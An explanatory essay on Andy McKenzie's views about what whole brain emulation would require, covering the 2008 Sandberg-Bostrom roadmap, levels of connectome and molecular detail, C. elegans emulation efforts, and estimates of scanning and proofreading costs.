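# Andy McKenzie on what whole brain emulation would require and when it might come

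## Whole brain emulation, the 2008 roadmap and McKenzie's interest in the question

Whole brain emulation, often called "uploading", is a proposed way of copying one particular brain into a computer. A laboratory would scan the brain's structure in fine detail, software would turn the scans into a model of its cells and connections, and a computer would run the model. If the copy were good enough, it would behave much as the original did and keep its memories. The idea appeared in science fiction long before technical work on it began. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap setting out what engineers and neuroscientists would have to achieve.

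Andy McKenzie works on structural brain preservation, which tries to keep a brain's physical structure intact after legal death in the hope that later technology can use the information in it. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain or revived a preserved one. The practical concern in this work is what a preserved brain must still contain by the time anyone knows how to read it.

### What there is to copy

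The brain works through neurons, cells that carry electrical signals along thin branches. Neurons pass signals on at synapses, junctions where the sending cell usually releases chemicals that the receiving cell detects. The electrical signal is a movement of ions (charged atoms) through ion channels, protein pores in the cell's outer membrane that open and close. Neurons with different mixes of channels respond differently to the same input. A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons, here at the scale of single synapses. An engram is the lasting physical trace that stores a memory.

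In *Structural brain preservation*, McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) use the speed of recall to link engrams to the connectome. People can recall an old memory in less than a second, even though recall involves brain regions millimetres to centimetres apart. McKenzie and his colleagues think only the flow of ions through the connectome is fast and widespread enough to explain this. A long-term memory should therefore be stored in whatever directs that flow, which includes the wiring and very probably certain molecules along it, such as ion channels and the receptors at synapses.

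Surgeons can temporarily stop the brain's electrical activity by cooling a patient, without much effect on long-term memory or personality. McKenzie and colleagues infer from such cases that stable structures hold long-term memories. They are less hopeful about short-term memories, which probably depend on the cells' temporary state.

### Emulation, simulation and the mindfile

Sandberg and Bostrom take the word "emulation" from computer science, where it means reproducing the inner workings of one machine on another. A simulation only has to match the outward results. They also give a strict version of the distinction. Take a system whose state at time *t* is *x(t)*. A rule *f* computes the next state from the input *I* and the present state, and a rule *g* turns the state into an output *O*:

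*x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))* and *O(t) = g(x(t))*

A model of the system has its own state *X* and its own rules *F* and *G*. The model simulates the system if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, from the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the system only if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

This standard is too strict for brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial error grows until the model and the original diverge. But brains have meaningful states despite being noisy. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does something the original might well have done.

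An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, is far from passing this test. Its design is loosely based on the brain's connected units, and it learns the strengths of its connections from data. However capable it becomes, it is not a copy of any individual's brain. A generic brain simulation comes closer, since its builders use realistic neurons and take their numbers from measurements on many animals. Sandberg and Bostrom count a simulation of a whole organism as a useful milestone but not a true emulation, because it describes a species rather than an individual.

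A mindfile is a large archive of what a person said, wrote, saw and did. *Lifelogging as life extension*, a page on the online forum LessWrong, describes the hope that recording enough about someone's identity may make it possible to reconstruct the person after death. *Digital Immortality* points out that writers use "digital immortality" both for this kind of reconstruction and for uploading from a brain scan.

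McKenzie answered one such plan on LessWrong, posting as Andy_McKenzie. The plan relied on camera glasses and on EEG caps, which record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. McKenzie gave the example of a video of someone watching a game of bridge. The video would not show why that game reminded the viewer of their grandparents or how it shifted their mood. Recording a brain's output does not preserve what generates it, and McKenzie compared the plan to rebuilding an AI model from a small part of its chat logs.

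In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, a mindfile is a sample of inputs and outputs, and many different rules *F* would fit the same sample. McKenzie concedes that enough behavioural data might in theory let someone infer the underlying computation, but thinks this would take orders of magnitude more data than glasses and caps could collect, as well as data on the brain's internal states. The remaining disagreement is about how much data is needed, and McKenzie gives no figure. McKenzie is surely right about the proposed equipment, because sensors on the scalp do not measure the strength of a single synapse.

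### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, and they call it a first draft. They divide the work into three capabilities.

Scanning starts with fixing the brain tissue, perhaps staining it, and cutting it into pieces small enough to handle. A microscope then has to image every piece in enough detail to show the smallest parts that matter. Translation turns the images into a model. Software corrects distortions, fills in missing data and traces each cell through the images. It also has to find the synapses, identify the cell types and estimate the parameters for a mathematical model of each part. Simulation means running the model on a computer with enough memory, processing power and internal bandwidth. The model would also need a simulated body and a simulated environment.

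The boldest part of the plan is that it doesn't require understanding how a brain produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that a complete database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment would be enough. Intelligence would emerge from running the rules, even if no one could explain it.

The rules would still be hard to work out. Sandberg and Bostrom have to assume that scientists can understand the chosen parts well enough to model them accurately, and they grant that building an emulation requires some functional understanding. They leave open how much function scientists can deduce from images. Electron microscopy was the only method they knew of with enough resolution to follow connections between synapses, and it gave limited information about the tissue's chemical state.

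The plan also depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that there is some level of detail below which a modeller can ignore what happens in the brain. A computer's logic does not depend on the exact path of each electron, so an emulator can copy the logic and ignore the electrons. In turbulent water, the large movements depend on the small ones, so a model cannot leave the small ones out. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if brains resemble turbulence in this respect, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

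To discuss where that level might lie, they adapted a scale that John Fiala, a participant, had introduced at the workshop. From level 4 to level 10, each level includes everything in the one before it and adds finer detail.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing at a high level, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions, wired in the pattern common to the species |
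| 3 | Analog network population model | Neurons or groups of neurons, by their average activity over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | The firing of neurons and the changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the products of metabolism |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
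| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together into larger units |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those units lie, and the internal geometry of the cell |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The positions of molecules, or the mechanics of all of them |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Modeling the brain as a few coarse modules would take only modest hardware, but the builder would have to know what each module computes, which is close to understanding how the whole brain works. At the molecular end of the scale, the physics is better understood, but an emulation would need enormous amounts of data and computing, perhaps impossibly large ones at level 11.

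In an informal poll, the workshop's participants appeared to agree on levels 4 to 6. Two people were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others suggested that early emulations might need elements from levels 8 and 9, even if later ones could do without them. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to one brain, and expected that a full account of ion channels, signalling inside cells and chance variation at synapses would require level 6 or finer. Other participants put the minimum for an individual brain at level 5. The group expected levels 4 to 6 to require images with a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre).

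People have kept referring to the poll for years, although the report names only thirteen participants and no experiment had settled the question they were answering. Sandberg and Bostrom also considered the question open. They wanted small scanning and simulation projects to find the right level, and they allowed that it might be deeper than level 6.

They also grade success. A complete scan and a database of parts are at the bottom. A model that produces generic brain activity, such as the pattern of deep sleep, ranks above these, followed by one with the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. Only the next grade, the "individual brain emulation", is whole brain emulation in the sense that matters to someone hoping for revival. Its activity must resemble that of the original brain more than that of any other, and it must keep most of the original's memories and skills.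 Researchers could test this directly by training an animal before the scan and then checking whether the emulation still gives the trained response. Sandberg and Bostrom list further grades for consciousness and personal identity but do not pursue them.

### McKenzie's work and conflict of interest

Most of McKenzie's research concerns how brain tissue changes after death and how chemicals can halt those changes. The main method is aldehyde fixation, in which chemicals such as formaldehyde or glutaraldehyde link the tissue's molecules together and hold them in place. Brain banks, which store donated brains for research, have used it on tens of thousands of brains. Since 2019 McKenzie has written or co-written reviews of glutaraldehyde's effects, pumping fixative through the brain's blood vessels, changes in brain cells after death, and long-term storage of fixed brains in fluid.

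McKenzie works at Sparks Brain Preservation, formerly Oregon Brain Preservation, a non-profit founded by Jordan Sparks that offers preservation to the public. Its method is contentious even among people who hope for revival. Cryonics Society's *A New Cryonics?*, a profile of Sparks, says that cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures, has until now implicitly aimed to revive the patient's present body. It also says that nobody, including Sparks' organisation, knows how to preserve a human brain properly for recovery.

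McKenzie writes for a general audience in several places. The Andy_McKenzie account on LessWrong dates from 2009, and its first post on brain preservation from 2015. In a March 2022 post, McKenzie proposed brain preservation as a cause for charitable funding, and five more posts on preservation and attitudes to death followed in 2024. Some posts also appear on McKenzie's Substack, "Neurobiology Notes". A separate set of online essays covers the neuroscience in more depth. McKenzie describes these essays as work in progress, expects much in them to be wrong, and asks readers for corrections.

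McKenzie (2025), in *Why I'm not trying to freeze and revive a mouse*, discloses an "obviously major conflict of interest". The post calls aldehyde fixation through the blood vessels the gold standard for preserving the structure of a whole brain, and McKenzie's employer was then the only organisation offering it for this purpose. The employer benefits if people believe that a fixed brain keeps what a later emulation would need, so McKenzie's claims about this deserve closer reading than McKenzie's remarks on microscopes or software.

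### Why a preservation researcher needs a view on emulation

Glutaraldehyde locks most of a cell's proteins in place within minutes, and it kills the cell. Nobody can thaw or rinse a fixed brain and start it again, so preserving one makes sense only if some later technology can use the information. McKenzie (2024), in *How likely is brain preservation to work?*, splits the chance of success into six parts:

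- the procedure, at its best, keeps enough information
- the particular case does not fall too far short of that best
- the brain stays preserved
- civilisation survives
- civilisation develops a technology for revival
- somebody uses that technology on the person in question

McKenzie warns against multiplying the six as if they were independent. If the procedure does keep the information, evidence for this should accumulate, the field should grow, and more money should go into revival. The last step looks weakest. McKenzie writes in the 2025 post that the technologies underlying revival advance for unrelated economic reasons, and that nobody without billions of dollars can change their pace.

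That post describes three proposed routes to revival. Robert Freitas has proposed conventional cell repair, which would mend the damaged cells in place. Ralph Merkle's proposal depends on molecular nanotechnology, machines that could handle matter molecule by molecule. Computers would infer the most likely original state of the brain's molecules, and the machines would then restore it, cutting the links that the fixative had made. Kenneth Hayworth's route is whole brain emulation, which would involve slicing the preserved brain, scanning the slices with electron microscopes and building a model from the images. All three took part in the 2007 Oxford workshop, so research on preservation and emulation has shared people as well as problems from early on.

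McKenzie expects emulation to arrive first, if any of the three ever does, followed by molecular nanotechnology. McKenzie thinks cell repair is less likely and doubts that it could manage detailed molecular repairs, but does not rule it out. In another comment from the Andy_McKenzie account, McKenzie described the organisation, then called Oregon Brain Preservation, as agnostic about the method of revival.

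This neutrality matters to the many people who do not regard an emulation as survival, some of whom turn down aldehyde fixation because they think it commits them to one. McKenzie calls that association "highly unfortunate". He argues that any nanotechnology able to reverse the damage done by death or freezing could also undo the fixative's links. McKenzie and colleagues add that enzymes in living cells already repair links of this sort, so removing them is physically possible. This does not show that anyone could remove them throughout a whole brain, and the researchers warn in the same paper that the gap between present abilities and either technology "may prove insurmountable".

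McKenzie does not work on emulation directly and advises others against trying to build revival technology now, beyond basic sketches. In the 2025 post, McKenzie compares such an attempt to that of someone in the 1930s who wanted to write a video game before the transistor was invented, and who would have done better to stay healthy and wait. McKenzie has therefore published a good deal on what a preserved brain must retain, but no full estimate of what an emulation would cost.

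## How much detail about a brain an emulation would need

Nobody knows exactly which physical features of the brain store a memory, so McKenzie works largely by elimination. If a feature disappears and the memory survives, that feature cannot have been the only thing storing it. McKenzie applies this to the fast recall of long-term memories, partly because people value those memories and partly because they allow a clear test, which is whether someone can read a memorised password out of the copy.

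### From memories to molecules

People remember things for decades, so whatever stores a memory has to last that long, or the brain has to keep renewing it. Most proteins at synapses have half-lives of about two to five days, but a synapse can outlast its proteins because new copies replace the old ones. Synapses may also drift in strength while the network as a whole works as before. McKenzie therefore treats longevity as a clue to what stores memories, but gives it less weight than the other evidence.

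Because recall is so fast, McKenzie thinks it relies on the flow of ions through the connectome, and he rules out many slower processes. Microglia, the brain's immune cells, take seconds to minutes to move their branches. A cell needs about 16 seconds to copy a short gene and another minute to build the protein. These processes may help to form a memory, but they are too slow to be part of recalling one. A structure that changes slowly can still matter if it affects the fast signals, as the shape of a cell does.

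McKenzie relies most on evidence from events that disrupt the brain's chemistry. When blood stops reaching the brain, potassium leaves the neurons and electrical activity stops. A few minutes later the ions shift again, and synapses release an enormous amount of neurotransmitter. Yet people and animals have recovered from as long as ten minutes of this without gross neurological deficits. Cortical spreading depression, a disturbance that can follow a head injury or seizure, also redistributes ions and neurotransmitters, and patients mostly keep their long-term memories. In the 1970s, doctors treating liver failure tried "total body washout", replacing a patient's blood with a cold salt solution until red cells made up about 1 per cent of the fluid, compared with the normal 35 to 48 per cent. Some of these patients recovered with no neurological deficits.

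Each of these events disturbs small molecules that move freely in water but leaves in place what McKenzie calls anchored molecules, mostly proteins and other large molecules fixed in the mesh inside and around cells. Afterwards, the anchored pumps and enzymes return the small molecules to their usual concentrations. McKenzie concludes that the anchored molecules hold the memories.

McKenzie names several gaps in the evidence. The clinical reports rarely mention memory tests, so McKenzie has to assume that "no deficits" covers memory. Washout removes only what can pass from the brain into the blood. The separate cases also don't show that a brain can safely lose several features at once, as a dying brain may. If two features carry the same information, a brain can lose either one safely but not both.

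According to McKenzie, someone would need to know the composition and location of each anchored molecule. Composition matters because changing a single building block of a protein can change what the protein does. Location matters too, since a blended brain would still contain all its molecules but no memories. A molecule's shape also affects how it works, but McKenzie thinks a future laboratory could usually infer it, because composition and surroundings determine how most proteins fold.

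Prion-like proteins are an awkward exception, because their shape depends on their history. One of them, CPEB, sits at synapses, and researchers have linked it to memory storage. McKenzie answers that these proteins clump into fibres, so their shapes could be inferred from their positions. McKenzie would be wrong if some molecule had a shape that lasted for years, played a direct part in recall and left no trace in composition or location. McKenzie knows of no candidate. Fixation and freezing can both alter protein shapes, so the method that McKenzie's employer sells depends on this conclusion. McKenzie is less sure about lipids, the fatty molecules that make up about half of the brain's dry weight, because some preservation methods remove them.

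### One synapse at five levels of detail

People use "connectome" to mean anything from a list of connections to a full molecular map. McKenzie separates five levels of detail, each of which adds to the one before. A synapse where neuron A contacts a branch of neuron B can serve as an example.

The *adjacency connectome* is a table of which cells connect to which. It would show that neuron A connects to neuron B, and perhaps that they share three synapses, but not whether A excites or inhibits B, how strongly, or how long the signal takes to arrive. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, the number of synapses between two neurons is a poor guide to how strongly one affects the other. McKenzie sees almost no chance that this level of detail could describe a memory.

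The *cell membrane connectome* is a three-dimensional outline of every cell. It shows how large the contact between A and B is. Contact sizes vary as much as 40-fold, and a larger contact usually means more receptors on B's side. The shapes of the two cells also give some evidence of their types. But the map leaves out synaptic vesicles, the small packets in which A stores its neurotransmitter, and without them it can be hard to tell whether the contact is a synapse at all. McKenzie thinks this map contains most of the important information but almost certainly isn't enough for an emulation.

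The *ultrastructural feature connectome* adds whatever else an electron microscope can show inside and around the cells. Counting the vesicles at A's membrane helps to estimate the strength of the synapse, and their appearance helps to show whether A excites or inhibits B. In fruit flies, software has identified neurotransmitters from electron microscope images with 87 to 94 per cent accuracy. McKenzie suspects that this level of detail would not be enough, but considers it an open question.

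The *epigenetic-annotated connectome* adds information from each cell's nucleus about which genes the cell uses. This would show which channels and receptors B makes and roughly how many, but it would not directly show how B distributes them among its synapses. McKenzie also leaves open whether this level of detail would be enough.

The *biomolecule-annotated connectome* records where particular molecules lie. The scan would measure B's receptors directly, rather than estimating them from the size of the contact, along with the calcium channels in A that trigger release. McKenzie argues that a map of every molecule would have to be enough, because what a synapse does depends on its structure. That is close to true by definition, and it is harder to determine how few molecules would be enough.

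McKenzie's best guess is that an emulation would need a "sparse" annotation of fewer than about 100 kinds of molecule, a cut-off McKenzie admits is arbitrary. That is a small fraction of the roughly 6,620 kinds of protein that researchers have found in and around synapses. So few might be enough because much of the information is redundant. Some proteins may be equally common at every synapse. Others may differ between cells but not within a cell, so a few measurements per cell would be enough. The levels of others may depend only on the size of the synapse. The scan would have to measure a molecule at every synapse only if nothing else predicted its level there. McKenzie's candidates for annotation include unusually long-lived molecules, proteins that organise the synapse, and connexins, which form direct electrical connections between cells.

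Nobody knows how many kinds of detail an emulation would need. If it needs a "rich" annotation of more than 100 kinds, McKenzie expects mapping a human brain this way to be at least many decades away.

Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, also argue that wiring without molecular measurements is not enough. In some cases, a synapse's size and the types of cell it joins predict a substantial part of its response, but synapses that look alike can behave differently. The researchers propose measuring the molecules and the electrical behaviour of the same pieces of tissue, then training software to predict the behaviour from the molecules. The software would give a range of likely values for each synapse.

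Kording and colleagues seem to want the map to record positions more finely than McKenzie does. For example, the distance between a vesicle and the nearest calcium channel affects how readily the vesicle releases its contents. McKenzie expects to infer such distances from the organiser proteins that maintain them, whereas Kording and colleagues want the map to include nanometre-scale arrangements. Their training data could show who is right, but nobody has collected it yet.

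### The worm that nobody has emulated

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published its wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986, but forty years later no one has emulated the worm faithfully. One possible reason is that a connectome does not contain what an emulator needs.

McKenzie has three replies. The original map was coarse because it combined data from several worms and left out synapse sizes, which researchers first mapped in 2012. Any map also needs a functional model, meaning rules for how a cell or synapse of a given structure behaves over time. Finally, a map of cell membranes may contain too little detail, which McKenzie believes anyway.

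The complaint about the map is much weaker now. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, count about ten connectomes from individual worms, and a remapping in 2019 added estimates of synaptic strength. Better maps have not produced a faithful emulation, but they have shown that 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex. To emulate a particular worm, researchers would need that worm's own map, and they very rarely record activity and map wiring in the same animal.

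The lack of functional models is still a good explanation. BAAIWorm, a simulation from 2024, puts detailed electrical models of 136 neurons in a simulated body, which crawls in a realistic zigzag towards a chemical source. Its builders checked their single-neuron models against recordings from five neurons and estimated the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. This doesn't show that anyone can infer a synapse's behaviour from its structure because, as Kording and colleagues point out, many different settings can produce the same activity.

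There is also good evidence that a wiring diagram leaves out some of the ways neurons communicate. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also affect each other through chemicals that act outside synapses. Many of these chemicals are neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids. The 2026 review *Caenorhabditis elegans in neuroscience* describes them as an extensive signalling network with a different structure from the synaptic one. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that included neuropeptides.

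More recent work has not fully explained how the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour are related. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (December 2025) repeats the light experiment in a model of a core set of neurons, so that researchers can compare the simulated responses with the measured ones. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* (2025) says the anatomical wiring alone is not enough to understand how the worm works. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) still describes the exact relationship as unresolved, although it notes that highly connected "hub" neurons are strongly associated with activity across the brain.

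All this supports McKenzie's view that a wiring map needs molecular annotation, but it makes a sparse annotation seem less likely to be enough. The worm has about 160 genes for neuropeptide precursors and about 150 for their receptors. A scan that had to measure every product of these genes directly would have to measure far more than 100 kinds of molecule. Gene activity in each cell might predict most of them, in which case a sparse annotation could still be enough.

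Evidence about neuropeptides also challenges McKenzie's argument from speed. McKenzie sets aside receptors that take seconds or longer to act, but allows that some faster receptors in the same general family may take part in recall. In the light experiment, many fast effects depended on the vesicles that release neuropeptides. The worm results may not apply well to people, since many worm neurons send graded signals instead of the all-or-nothing spikes common in mammals.

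Kording and colleagues suggest using the worm to test whether molecular annotation improves predictions beyond what the known connectome provides, which would directly test McKenzie's third reply. Researchers would first have to get the chemicals that mark particular molecules through the worm's tough outer layer, which often blocks them. They would also need to combine the results with existing data on wiring and activity, which *CeDNe*, a software platform from 2025, is meant to do.

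### Hayworth, Seung and Gershman

In 2012 Kenneth Hayworth argued that electron microscopy of a whole fixed brain could be enough to emulate it. Experiments on other brains would show how the appearance of a cell or synapse relates to its behavior, and the emulator would use those relationships to infer behavior from the images. In McKenzie's terms, this is the ultrastructural level of detail.

Hayworth (2018), in *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self*, defends a slightly weaker position through a story about a patient preserved in 2032 and revived in 2098. In the story, the structural connectome alone gives a reasonably accurate emulation, and measuring a few key types of ion channel makes it more faithful. The footnotes give the scientific case. Long-standing models of the visual cortex explain what a neuron responds to by the pattern and strength of its connections, not by its particular density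 of channels. Many models of memory also use attractor networks, which settle into a stored pattern even when the cue is incomplete or noisy, and so should tolerate small errors in the estimates for each cell.

This is a good argument for tolerating random errors. It is weaker if the missing molecules carry information of their own. Hayworth suggests, for example, that Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, may store some learned information through changes that are not visible in the shapes of their synapses. He proposes imaging more than the structural connectome if necessary.

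By 2018, Hayworth's and McKenzie's views had become fairly close. Hayworth treats molecular labels as a way to improve an emulation that might already work, and mentions only a few types of channel. McKenzie expects some labels to be necessary and has a longer list of candidates. Both advocate aldehyde fixation, so their agreement that a fixed brain keeps enough information is not independent evidence.

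Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist, popularized the idea with a 2010 talk, "I Am My Connectome". McKenzie thinks Seung was mainly describing the cell membrane level. In a 2012 book, Seung added models of the different cell types and called the result the "connectome plus", which McKenzie places close to the epigenetic-annotated level.

Samuel Gershman, another neuroscientist, raised a broader objection when *Live Science* asked about Nectome, a brain preservation company. Gershman said that emulation would also require knowing how strong synapses are, whether they excite or inhibit, how fast they act, which neuromodulators are present and what state the dendritic spines are in. Neuromodulators are chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, and spines are the small bumps on which many synapses sit. Gershman's list rests on the assumption that synapses store memories, which Gershman did not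 take for granted.

McKenzie thinks this attacks a position that preservation researchers do not hold. When Hayworth proposed a brain preservation prize in 2011, he already asked for connectivity plus enough molecular information to infer how neurons and synapses function. That answers much of the list, but not the doubt about synapses. If neurons store memories in molecules elsewhere in the cell, a complete molecular map would still capture them. A sparse map would capture them only if its designers chose the right molecules, and they cannot choose reliably until they know where memories are stored.

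Zanichelli and colleagues describe which details an emulation needs as a central, unresolved question. They thank McKenzie and Hayworth for advice, and two of them also co-wrote the paper with Kording, so these sources overlap.

### Measuring a brain and simulating one

McKenzie's levels describe what someone must measure in a brain, while the roadmap's describe what a computer must simulate. The detail measured and the detail simulated can differ. In Hayworth's story, the scan measures ion channels, but the emulation replaces them with simpler equations. A modeller can also simulate more than the scan measured, for instance by giving each neuron the channels typical of its cell type.

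McKenzie does not match the two scales level by level. A rough match would look like this:

| McKenzie's level | Roadmap level it could support | What modellers would still have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacency | 3, average activity of neurons | The sign, strength and timing of connections |
| Cell membrane | 4, spiking neurons, in part | Neurotransmitters and firing properties |
| Ultrastructural feature | 4, or 5 with typical values for each cell type | Ion channels and receptors |
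| Epigenetic-annotated | 5, electrophysiology | The positions of channels within each cell |
| Biomolecule-annotated, sparse | 5 and perhaps 6, metabolism | Small molecules and any proteins left unmeasured |
| Biomolecule-annotated, rich | 7 to 9, proteins and their complexes | Small molecules and the shapes of proteins |

The participants in the 2007 workshop favoured levels 4 to 6, which would require almost as much detail as a molecular map, judging by the roadmap's chapter on scanning. For models that divide each neuron into small electrical compartments, Sandberg and Bostrom want data on ion channels, receptors, neurotransmitters, gene expression and chemical changes at synapses, as well as on the shapes of cells. They also think it "very likely" that an emulation would need neuromodulators and ion channels that nobody had discovered by 2008.

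Level 6 includes the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules, which McKenzie says a brain can lose without losing its memories. His claim is compatible with level 6, because an emulation could need these concentrations to run without needing their exact values from the moment of death. McKenzie expects to work out normal starting values from the anchored pumps and enzymes that maintain them. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise think it very unlikely that an emulation needs the brain's momentary state, citing people who recovered after coma or near-drowning in cold water. They expect the copy to lose its memory of the time just before the scan.

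## From a preserved brain to a running model

To emulate a preserved brain, a laboratory would have to scan it, trace its cells through the images, infer what damage had hidden, add functional models and run the result on a computer. McKenzie has written at length about the inference step and much less about the others.

### Scanning and tracing

The software that traces cells through electron microscope images sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces or merges pieces of different neurons, so human proofreaders have to correct its work. According to Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for some mouse neurons, which are larger and have more branches.

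In *Why I'm not trying to freeze and revive a mouse*, McKenzie describes proofreading as one of the main bottlenecks in emulation today, but expects advances in computation to make it much faster within five to ten years. The post gives no figures, but results from other groups suggest the prediction is reasonable, at least for well-preserved tissue.

Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 plan for mapping a whole mouse brain, estimated that manual proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years. Schons gives the plan's other estimates as $200–300 million for imaging, $7–21 billion for proofreading and up to 17 years for the whole project.

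In May 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a program that looks for ways to join neuron fragments and rejects joins that would give a neuron an implausible shape. Its developers tested it on axons, the long output branches of neurons, in a sample of mouse cortex. They found that proofreaders could work up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain had assumed. Dividing Wellcome's figure by 84 leaves about 1,200 person-years, a large but no longer absurd amount of work.

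Software has saved less in a finished project. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a program that learns from corrections human proofreaders have already made. The researchers ran it on a million loose fragments from the nervous system of a male fruit fly, whose map appears in *See a map of the male fruit fly brain* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). The program proposed 200,000 joins accurate enough to accept automatically, which saved about four person-years of proofreading. A large connectome takes an estimated 50 to 100 person-years to proofread.

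E11 Bio, a non-profit research group, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its PRISM method uses viruses to make each neuron in a living mouse produce a random mix of 18 added proteins, which acts as a barcode. Researchers then soak slices of the brain in a gel that swells and stretches the tissue, so an ordinary light microscope can show individual synapses. Antibodies make the proteins glow, so the software can follow a neuron's barcode instead of a grey outline.

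*E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which the software could trace labelled neurons eight times as far before making an error and could rejoin neurons across gaps in the tissue. Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, allow 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 barcodes, and 80 per cent of the cells had a unique barcode. The sample was only a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, however, and a mouse brain is about 50,000 times larger.

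Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, predicted that the method could produce a mouse connectome within five years, or by the end of 2029. Balwit, in *Barcoding Brains*, gives the target cost as $100 million. A proposal from the think tank IFP gives a figure as low as about $30 million, but Payne, who launched E11 Bio, co-wrote it. Schons expects a first mouse connectome to cost in the low hundreds of millions if software takes over nearly all the proofreading. The US National Institutes of Health's slower programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

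PRISM's barcodes can't help with a human brain that is already in storage, because only living neurons can make them. The swelling gel might still be useful, since antibodies can also show where a brain's own proteins are, and McKenzie wants a map to record some of these proteins. But Balwit notes that the process washes out lipids. In a LessWrong comment, Andy_McKenzie was not convinced that removing lipids is worth the risk, because they may hold information too.

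### From a cubic millimetre to a whole human brain

In May 2024 a Harvard laboratory and Google released a map of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex. The images take up 1.4 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and show roughly 150 million synapses. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so a simple scale-up gives:

- 1.4 petabytes × 1.2 million ≈ 1.7 million petabytes of images
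- 150 million synapses × 1.2 million ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses

The second result is crude because synapses are not equally dense everywhere, but it is close to the figure of about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses in recent work. One of McKenzie's essays cites 10¹⁶, nearly 60 times as many. With 86 billion neurons, that would mean more than 100,000 synapses per neuron, compared with about 2,000 for the lower figure. If the lower figure is right, the finished map would be much smaller, but the amount of scanning would be the same because it depends on the brain's volume.

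Wellcome's estimates for a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres allow a similar calculation for time and money. They assume 20 electron microscopes running for five years, or 100 microscope-years.

| | Mouse brain | Per cubic millimetre | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope time | 100 years | 0.2 years | 240,000 years |
| Imaging cost | $200–300 million | $0.4–0.6 million | $480–720 billion |
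| Manual proofreading | 100,000 person-years | 200 person-years | 240 million person-years |
| Proofreading cost | $7–21 billion | $14–42 million | $17–50 trillion |

If proofreading became 84 times faster, its cost for a human brain would fall to roughly $200–600 billion. Imaging would then be at least as expensive, so a human scan could still be unaffordable even if McKenzie is right about proofreading. Schons assumes cheaper methods and extrapolates to about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each later one.

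Payne estimates that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. At the same price, storing the images of a human brain would cost more than $2 trillion. Payne proposes compressing the images as they come off the microscope. Compression is riskier for a damaged brain, because a faint detail that looks like noise at first might later help to show where something used to be.

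### Working out what damage has hidden

McKenzie doesn't think a connectome has to survive intact. If what is left could have come from only one original connectome, the information is still there. An inference channel is a surviving feature that can be used to work out a lost or damaged one.

Researchers have already done this on a small scale. Some fixation methods shrink the fluid-filled space between cells. In 2013, a group used software to expand this space from 8 per cent of the tissue's volume to about 20 per cent, the level they expected in a living brain. In another study, researchers removed the odour receptor RNA from data on nerve cells in the nose, then used each cell's other RNA to predict which receptor it makes.

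McKenzie's most interesting candidates for repairing the wiring are the protocadherins, a family of proteins on the surface of neurons. Each neuron in the cortex produces a partly random set of up to 15 of them. The proteins help a neuron recognise its own branches, which then avoid each other. One subgroup alone has 22 members that assemble in fours, allowing up to 22⁴ = 234,256 different assemblies.

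Suppose a crack cuts through a bundle of thin branches and the broken ends no longer line up. An electron microscope would show many grey stumps on both sides. If the scan also measured the protocadherins on each stump, researchers could match stumps that carry the same combination, much as PRISM matches its barcodes across a gap. Each combination would only have to be unique among nearby branches.

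PRISM therefore gives the idea some support, but its designers chose plentiful proteins that fill the whole cell and tested them in well-preserved mouse tissue. McKenzie's natural barcodes would have to remain readable after the damage. He says that if the molecules around a synapse decay or drift too far, nobody will be able to tell where the synapse was or which cells it joined. He recalls once giving cultured cells 1,000 times the intended dose of a chemical. By the next morning their membranes had broken into pieces, and he can't imagine any computer working out their original shapes.

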